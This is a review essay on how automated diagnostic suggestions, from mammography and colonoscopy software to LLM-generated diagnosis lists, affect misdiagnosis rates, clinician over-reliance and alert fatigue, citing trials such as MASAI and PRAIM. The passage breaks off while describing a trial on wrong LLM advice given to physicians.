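# Automated diagnostic suggestions: their effect on misdiagnosis, over-reliance and clinician fatigue

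## What diagnostic suggestions are and how often diagnoses go wrong

A diagnostic suggestion is a diagnosis, finding or risk that software presents to a clinician, who still makes the decision. The software may be an image-recognition program trained on mammograms, a statistical model that turns blood tests and vital signs into a risk score, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer a case description with possible diagnoses and reasons. The clinician may follow the suggestion, overrule it or never read it. Some programs issue results on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes one that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its results are not suggestions in this sense, because no specialist reads the images afterwards.

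### Marks, alerts and lists

Clinicians have for many years used software that marks images and video. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box around anything in the live picture that resembles one. The box appears while the doctor is searching, and the doctor has a moment to decide whether it surrounds a growth or a fold of the bowel wall.

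Breast screening allows more choice about when to use the software. A radiologist can see its marks while reading the mammogram, or read the mammogram unaided and then turn the marks on as a check. Software can also sort the images before a radiologist opens them. In *Fatigue in radiology*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) considered a program that removes the clearly normal images. They reasoned that the remaining images would be harder to read, and so perhaps more tiring, but that a higher proportion would show cancer, which tends to make readers better at spotting it.

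Risk alerts are based on the patient's electronic record. A hospital can run a model that recalculates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as new measurements come in and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The alert is most useful when it reaches a nurse or doctor before anyone has thought of sepsis, and it adds nothing if the team has already started antibiotics. The models also vary in quality. In the outside test that Sánchez cites, one sepsis model already in use had an "area under the curve" of only 0.63, which means that when given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the septic patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

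Written lists of diagnoses are the newest kind. In a randomised trial in the same review, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. Clinicians usually request these lists themselves, so they can ask early to get hypotheses or late to test a conclusion. Sánchez favours forming one's own hypotheses first and treating the output as one more piece of evidence, though he offers this as a framework and has no measurements of its effect on patients. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to request a list, a limitation that alerts and marks do not share.

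### What counts as a diagnostic error

The argument for diagnostic software starts from how many diagnoses go wrong without it, which is hard to estimate. A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis when the information to make the right one was available. The US National Academy of Medicine's broader definition also includes failing to explain the diagnosis to the patient. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, calls the Academy's definition the most widely used, but notes that some researchers use their own.

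None of these definitions specifies how long a delay must be to count as an error. Newman-Toker points out that in cancer studies the error rate can exceed 50% if a short delay (say, under a month) counts, and fall below 10% if only a delay of many months does. Rates for sepsis vary even more. The systematic review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* lists rates from 0.57% to 72.9%, but the studies behind those two figures measured very different things. The low figure is the share of emergency patients sent home after treatment for a fluid disorder or confusion who came back with sepsis within a month. The high one is the share of 59 patients admitted with sepsis whose provisional diagnosis did not mention it.

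The measured rate of misdiagnosis depends as much on the counting method as on the definition. In a chart review, clinicians read old records and judge whether a colleague missed something. They see only what the colleague wrote down, and they already know what happened to the patient. Autopsies give firmer answers, but only about patients who died, and hospitals now perform few. Following up with patients, for instance by telephone, identifies people who got worse elsewhere. Newman-Toker reports that at two academic hospitals, follow-up found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events in emergency patients as chart review did, and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis.

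### The main estimates

The most quoted estimate of outpatient diagnostic errors is that they affect 5.08% of US adults a year, or about 12 million people. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, based it mainly on 212,165 primary care visits by 81,483 patients in 2006 and 2007. A computer search found visits that were followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or an unscheduled return, and reviewers then read samples of the records. They found errors in 20.9% of the sampled visits before a hospital stay, 5.4% of those before another visit, and 2.1% of the rest. Scaled up, this came to 5,126 errors, or 6.29 for every 100 patients. About 80.5% of US adults see a doctor in a given year, so the rate for all adults is 5.06%. Adding missed colorectal and lung cancers from two other studies raised it to 5.08%.

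The weakest part of the estimate is "the rest". That group is so large that it accounts for about 4,100 of the 5,126 errors, but its error rate is based on only 13 errors in 614 records. If the reviewers had found 7 errors, the same calculation would give a national rate of about 3.2%, and if they had found 20, it would give more than 7%. Singh and colleagues think 5% is too low, because charts leave things out and a 14-day search misses diseases that develop slowly.

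The usual figure for serious harm from misdiagnosis is 795,000 Americans who die or become permanently disabled each year. This is an estimate from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023). For stroke, the researchers started with about 952,000 US cases a year. Clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis in 17.5% of them, and 9.8% of all stroke patients suffer serious harm after such an error, or about 94,000 people. The researchers repeated this calculation for 15 dangerous diseases, with miss rates from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. They applied averages to the other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, and reached a total of 603,000. In clinical studies, those three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000 for all diseases.

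Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced the harm rates in this chain to five studies, with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the studies had asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to recall the disastrous ones. The critics also doubted that missing a secondary diagnosis does as much damage as missing a main one. They preferred the estimate of 549,000 that Newman-Toker and colleagues had obtained as a check, using main diagnoses only, though they accepted that this is still an enormous number. Hospital autopsy studies also support the smaller estimate. They suggest that misdiagnosis accounts for 8.4% of deaths, while the smaller estimate would mean that it accounts for 9.8% of US deaths and the larger one 14.1%. Both totals leave out false alarms and unnecessary treatment, which is a serious gap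 for anyone assessing software that can produce more of both.

Estimates of diagnostic error in hospitals have risen as reviewers have looked harder. Older reviews put harmful diagnostic errors at 0.7% of inpatients. In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues estimated 7.2% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 9.8%), with severe harm in about 1.1% of patients. Two trained reviewers examined each of 675 general medical cases at a Boston hospital, and an expert panel reviewed the doubtful ones. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%) at five Swiss hospitals, and harm in 43 of those patients. Working separately, their two reviewers agreed on an error in only 18 patients. They settled most of the others by discussion, so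 a different pair could well have arrived at a different rate.

The most heated dispute is over error rates in emergency medicine. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of visits, or about 7.4 million a year. Emergency medicine organisations called its conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous" in a letter that Springston covers in *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*. Their criticism of the data had some merit, because the overall figures rest on four small studies from outside the US, as Lin, Burke and colleagues note in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025).

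Lin and colleagues instead used American insurance records, covering 302,837 hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over for ten dangerous conditions. An emergency department had sent 4.5% of these patients home in the nine days before admission. Some of those visits would have been unrelated to the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which similar people visit anyway, which left 3.2%. The figure for spinal abscess was 15.6%. These results do not refute the agency's figure, because they cover people with ten particular diseases, not everyone who visits an emergency department. They also leave out anyone who died or recovered before a hospital could admit them, and because the researchers had no medical records, they could only describe the errors as "potential".

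*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026), a newer, prospective Swiss study, compared emergency and discharge diagnoses for 515 admitted patients and found a discrepancy in 10.1%. The researchers avoid the word "error" because a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake, and the discharge diagnosis can itself be wrong.

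Newman-Toker observes that the error rates for hospitals, emergency departments and primary care all fall between about 4% and 10%. They agree partly by chance, because the hospital figure he uses, 7.2%, counts only harmful errors, while the primary care figure, 6.29%, counts errors of any kind. A cautious estimate is that clinicians get at least one diagnosis in twenty wrong in ordinary practice, and far more for some diseases.

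### How to read the accuracy of a suggestion

Three measures come up in nearly every study of diagnostic software. Sensitivity is the share of sick people correctly flagged. Specificity is the share of healthy people correctly cleared. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts or positive results that are correct.

In the MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, radiologists working with the software had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, according to Sánchez. A "positive" here means the radiologists called the woman back for more tests. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 1.6 more per 1,000 were diagnosed between screening rounds (interval cancers), so roughly 8 women in 1,000 had cancer.

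| Per 1,000 women, rounded | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Cleared | 2 | 977 | 979 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Of the 21 women called back, 6 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. It is this low despite a specificity of 98.5% because the disease is rare. If 100 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 or 81 true positives and 13 or 14 false positives, a predictive value of 86%. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 992 of the 1,000 women.

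When a disease is rare, even a small drop in specificity adds many false alarms for each real case. Lowering specificity from 98.5% to 90% in the table raises the number of false alarms from 15 to 99, or about 15 for every cancer found. Clinicians who regularly see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, which is known as alert fatigue.

### Errors of knowledge and lapses of attention

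A radiologist who knows what a small tumour looks like can still miss one on the fortieth mammogram of the morning through a lapse of attention. An emergency doctor can listen carefully to a patient with fever and back pain and never think of a spinal abscess, either because they don't know enough about the condition or because they fail to reason from what they know.

Research on sustained attention began with radar operators, who spotted fewer aircraft the longer they watched the screen. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have also found that people are more likely to miss an abnormality when abnormalities are rare, as they are in screening, which is known as the prevalence effect. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton caution that laboratory results may not apply to experts at work, and a trial of over a million women in English breast screening found no sign that readers detected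 fewer cancers towards the end of a batch.

On hospital wards, knowledge and reasoning seem to matter more. Marx and colleagues found that clinicians had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 40 of the 52 patients with an error. One patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen leg with bleeding blisters, and the team diagnosed a common skin infection. When the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a clot in the lung. Surgeons did not operate for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue fast, until the next morning. The clinicians had all seen the leg but misjudged its importance.

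A list of diagnoses might have helped that team, if they had asked for one and believed it, but a mark on a photograph of the leg would not have. A mark might help a radiologist reading the fortieth mammogram, when a list would not, although Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that false marks can interrupt the reading and lead to more false positives. Alerts can work in either way, by drawing attention to a blood result no one has opened or by raising a disease no one has considered. The room for improvement also differs between fields. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites error rates of 2% to 5% in radiology and pathology, where diagnosis depends on looking at an image, and up to 15% in other clinical fields. Each kind of suggestion plausibly suits a particular kind of error, but Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether support helps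 most where knowledge is lacking.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about the main effect of automated diagnostic suggestions. One view is that they prevent missed diagnoses, because software does not tire and can bring up diseases the clinician has overlooked. Another is that they cause new errors, chiefly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. A third is that the software is often right and the main problem is under-reliance, where clinicians reject or ignore good advice. Much of the disagreement is about whether clinicians who use suggestions correct more errors than they adopt from the software, and whether fewer patients are harmed as a result. Researchers also disagree about whether suggestions help tired clinicians in particular, whether they reduce the workload or add to it, and whether anyone can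 reduce over-reliance without losing the benefit.

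## The case that suggestions prevent missed diagnoses

People who expect diagnostic software to prevent missed diagnoses point out that clinicians often miss things they know how to recognise. Breast screening provides the clearest evidence because the images stay on file. When a woman has an interval cancer, radiologists can re-examine the mammogram that a colleague passed as clear. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme and saw signs of cancer on 37 of them (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classed 17% as plain misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs. Hindsight probably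 inflates these figures, since the reviewers knew the women had cancer.

Software does not tire or lose concentration. It also misses some cancers, but on this view it can be useful without being better than a radiologist, as long as it catches some that the radiologist misses.

### The independent-reader argument

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers, independently of each other. Together they would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Many European screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, and software could in principle replace one of them or act as a third reader.

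Real pairs of readers do much worse than this. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's opinion. Of the 866 cancers found at screening or in the next two years, the first reader caught 616, or 71%. The second readers caught 82 of the other 250, which brought the total to 81%. If their misses had been independent of the first readers' misses, equally skilled second readers would have caught about 178, for a total of 92%. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), a second radiologist raised sensitivity only from 63.9% to 68.6%, though the second reader could see the first one's verdict.

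The main reason is that some cancers are hard for everyone to detect, and some are not on the image at all. Suppose 15 of 100 cancers are invisible at screening, and two readers each overlook 5 of the other 85, so each misses 20%, as before. Even if their lapses on the visible cancers are independent, both will miss the 15 invisible ones, so the second reader cuts the misses from 20 to about 15, not to 4.

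Software has much of the same difficulty. In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 10% of scans with the highest scores contained 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers. That 38% is still far better than the 10% expected by chance. In another Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer program gave its top score to 44.5% of interval cancers.

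However, a top score is not enough if the radiologist looks at the marked spot and sees nothing wrong. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covers 120 interval cancers with the top score. The software marked the right place in 93 of them, but only 25 of the 120 (21%) were both correctly marked and reasonably visible to the radiologists who reviewed the scans. If the Norwegian samples are comparable, radiologists could catch roughly one in ten interval cancers (21% of 44.5%) by acting on these marks.

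Clinicians also dismiss correct prompts. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. An early mammography program marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 (52%), so radiologists who acted on every correct mark would have found at least that many. The 19 radiologists found 42% with the program, up from 32% without it. They also wanted to recall more of the women without cancer when they used the program, 24% instead of 17%.

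### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for this view is the MASAI trial, the source of the previous section's example of predictive value. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up.

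The software in the trial, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The developers had calibrated the program to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10, so the great majority of women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on after finishing their own reading.

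Scans with a score above 9.8, about 1% of the total, carried a further label. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, which Hernström and colleagues present as evidence that a human has to make the final decision. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could refer the scan to a meeting of two colleagues.

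| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

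Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. Most scans in this group had one human reader instead of two.

The results for interval cancers were more modest. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. That range is compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that AI reduces these cancers by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

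MASAI is also not a clean test of the independent-reader argument, because the radiologists knew the score before they looked at the scan. Hernström and colleagues intended this as a way to use the prevalence effect. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high one would make them search harder. The design doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks, or giving the riskiest scans a second reader.

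Practice may also have improved detection. The gain was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more. Only sixteen radiologists took part, nearly all with more than five years of experience, and they used one brand of software in a programme that recalls about 2% of women. The result may not hold in programmes with less experienced readers or much higher recall rates.

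### PRAIM and the other breast screening studies

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which is larger and closer to ordinary practice. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each scan. The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two had used the software.

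The program, Vara, tagged more than half of all scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, the program showed an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The safety net comes close to the second reader described in the argument, because the radiologist reaches a verdict before seeing the program's result.

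The safety net appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The accepted alerts are still direct evidence that the software changed decisions for the better. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

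The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some read the scans tagged as normal with it and then switched to another viewer for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and give more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it. The raw recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, while the adjusted rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 against 38.3. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where there should have been none. But unlike MASAI's result on recalls, their claim that the software did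 not increase recalls depends on the statistical model.

The purest test of independence is the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that its radiologists read without seeing the AI results. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls. Software that worked separately was therefore about as good as a second radiologist, but the gain was much smaller than in MASAI.

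Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled the available studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Detection with AI was 1.13 times the standard rate in three randomised or paired trials (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55) and 1.22 times in five non-randomised studies (1.08 to 1.37). Ciurescu and colleagues note that confounding would produce this higher figure in the non-randomised studies, and they rely mainly on the randomised evidence. The interval for the trials is wide partly because there are few of them and they differ so much, and its width is a reason not to take MASAI's 29% as the typical gain.

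### Colonoscopy

Colonoscopy trials came earlier and found larger gains. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, as Sánchez reports. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients.

A more recent Danish trial found a similar effect. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Bräuner, Bielik and colleagues (2025) had four hospitals alternate between two weeks with the software and two weeks without it. Among 795 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without. The groups were not perfectly matched, since a larger share of the software group had come for a check after an earlier polyp removal (22.3% against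 14.2%). Among people who came for screening, where this imbalance does not arise, the gap was wider (74.4% against 58.1%).

The rate for less experienced endoscopists rose from 43.9% to 55.2%, about as much as the experts' rate did. The gain was not statistically significant, most likely because the less experienced group performed too few procedures (149).

The null result for large polyps is harder to dismiss. Endoscopists removed 623 polyps of 5 mm or less with the software and 478 without it, and 75 polyps of 10 mm or more with it and 71 without. They also removed more polyps that were not adenomas when using the software, 0.58 per patient compared with 0.47. Bräuner and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the software did not lead to unnecessary removals, because the share of patients who had only harmless polyps removed did not rise. That measure excludes patients who had harmless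 polyps removed along with an adenoma.

### The older mammography aids

Radiologists heard similar promises about computer-aided detection for mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program in 1998, and early studies were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes one from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and software could supposedly have prevented 77% of those misses. Medicare began paying extra for the technology in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

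Computer-aided detection performed poorly on mammograms in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports 32% more recalls and 20% more biopsies with the software, but no clear improvement in finding cancer. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician.

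Defenders could reply that this was early software, that many mammograms were still on film, and that radiologists were still learning. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software, and sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. These figures are not comparable with MASAI's, because Lehman and colleagues counted missed cancers for only one year after the scan. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result.

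*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial, compared one reader using software with two readers. Detection rates were almost identical, at 7.02 per 1,000 with the software and 7.06 with two readers, but the recall rate was higher with the software, at 3.9% against 3.4%. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that all the readers had at least six years of experience. The older aids may have been of some use to highly practised readers under trial conditions.

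The number of false marks probably explains much of the failure. Using the most optimistic estimate, a 20% rise in sensitivity from the software, Lehman and colleagues calculated that radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found. Radiologists who dismiss that many marks will dismiss some correct ones too. In PRAIM, by contrast, radiologists saw about 11 safety-net alerts for every cancer they found by accepting an alert.

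The objection does not refute the newer results, which come from much more selective software and, in MASAI's case, from a randomised trial. But it does show that a program's accuracy on stored images poorly predicts what happens when radiologists use it. American radiologists had used the older aids on millions of women before anyone established that the aids did not help.

### Overdiagnosis

The other objection is that finding more disease may not save lives. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it puts a woman through treatment she didn't need. Nobody can identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient, because doctors treat the cancer and never learn how it would have developed. The worry is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never will.

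The older aids had this problem. Lehman and colleagues found more in situ cancers with the software (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9) but no increase in invasive cancers. PRAIM looks similar. Detection of in situ cancer rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, and accounted for more than half of the total gain. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues leave open how much overdiagnosis there was.

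MASAI gives more grounds for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the additional small tumours measured 11 to 20 mm, so they were not the tiniest. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group, and no increase in low-grade in situ cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, interprets such figures as a clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

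The follow-up does not resolve this. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the difference should have been close to 76, but it is only about 33 even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have caused no symptoms for at least two years. The sensitivity figures do not resolve it either, because detecting a cancer that would never have harmed anyone counts towards the 80.5% just as detecting a dangerous one does.

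The same doubt applies to colonoscopy. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers, and doctors with higher detection rates have fewer patients who develop cancer between examinations. But those doctors may be more thorough in every way, whereas the extra growths found with the software in the Danish trial were mostly 5 mm or less, and many of these would never have become dangerous. Neither Repici's trial nor Wang's measured deaths or new cases of bowel cancer.

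The next round of breast screening should provide better evidence. If AI-supported reading finds dangerous cancers a round early, fewer women in that group should have cancer next time, especially large or advanced tumours. There should be no such drop if the extra cancers were harmless. Hernström and colleagues expect a fall in advanced cancers but say that only long-term follow-up can confirm it.

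## The case that suggestions cause new errors

Researchers who expect diagnostic software to cause new errors mostly accept that radiologists find more cancers with it. They worry that better overall results can include mistakes nobody would have made without the software. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on the problem from medicine and several other fields. They noted that most studies show better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

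These errors take two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows a wrong suggestion, for example by recalling a woman for more tests because the software marked a harmless shadow on her mammogram. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the software did not point it out. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour that the software left unmarked but that they would have noticed when reading alone. A single patient's record does not show what the clinician would have decided unaided, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know when the software is wrong.

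### Automation bias and its causes

Both errors can result from automation bias. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots use automated aids, described it in the 1990s as using a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

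Limited attention is part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked automation bias to complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An emergency doctor with six patients waiting has reason to spend less time on a scan that software has already read.

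Checking a suggestion also takes effort, and some suggestions take much more than others. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but to check that the software hasn't missed anything, they have to search the whole image, just as they would have without it. Sánchez points out that checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently.

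In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest that a proposed diagnosis acts as an anchor, leading physicians to focus on features that fit it. Software can present its answer before doctors have formed a view, whereas they usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice.

Finally, a run of correct outputs builds trust. If a program is wrong in one case out of 100, a clinician who checks every output will find nothing wrong 99 times, and each of those checks makes the next one seem less worthwhile. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a program's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several things to do at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Clinicians may therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate program's errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

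These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, and clinicians' own explanations vary. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who could revise their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI output and gave a reason when they did. Some changed their rating because the software had pointed to something they had overlooked, and about as many because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the software. This is worrying because clinicians can feel reassured without looking at the image again.

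### Following wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on commission errors is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and Sánchez describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

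| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

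The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, which presumably helped, rather than with unaided reading. Some radiologists would also have misread some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. To separate these effects, researchers need to record each clinician's answer before showing the suggestion. They do this when they measure relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers that clinicians keep when the software is wrong.

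In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI marks. In ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a normal widening where one artery branches off another. The inexperienced readers rated these ten scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers.

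Experience seems to have protected readers completely here, although each group had only three people. However, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 11 studies of whether experts and novices act differently on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often in four, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. Following advice less often helps only when the advice is wrong, so even those four studies do not establish that experts are better at telling good advice from bad.

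The problem also occurs outside imaging. In an experiment on diagnosing autism in children, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% when the software was wrong, according to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They felt somewhat more confident when using the software, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence was not related to whether the software was right.

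LLMs could make commission errors more likely because they give their reasons in fluent prose, even when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial that tested the effect of wrong LLM advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) as well as the usual reference works. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

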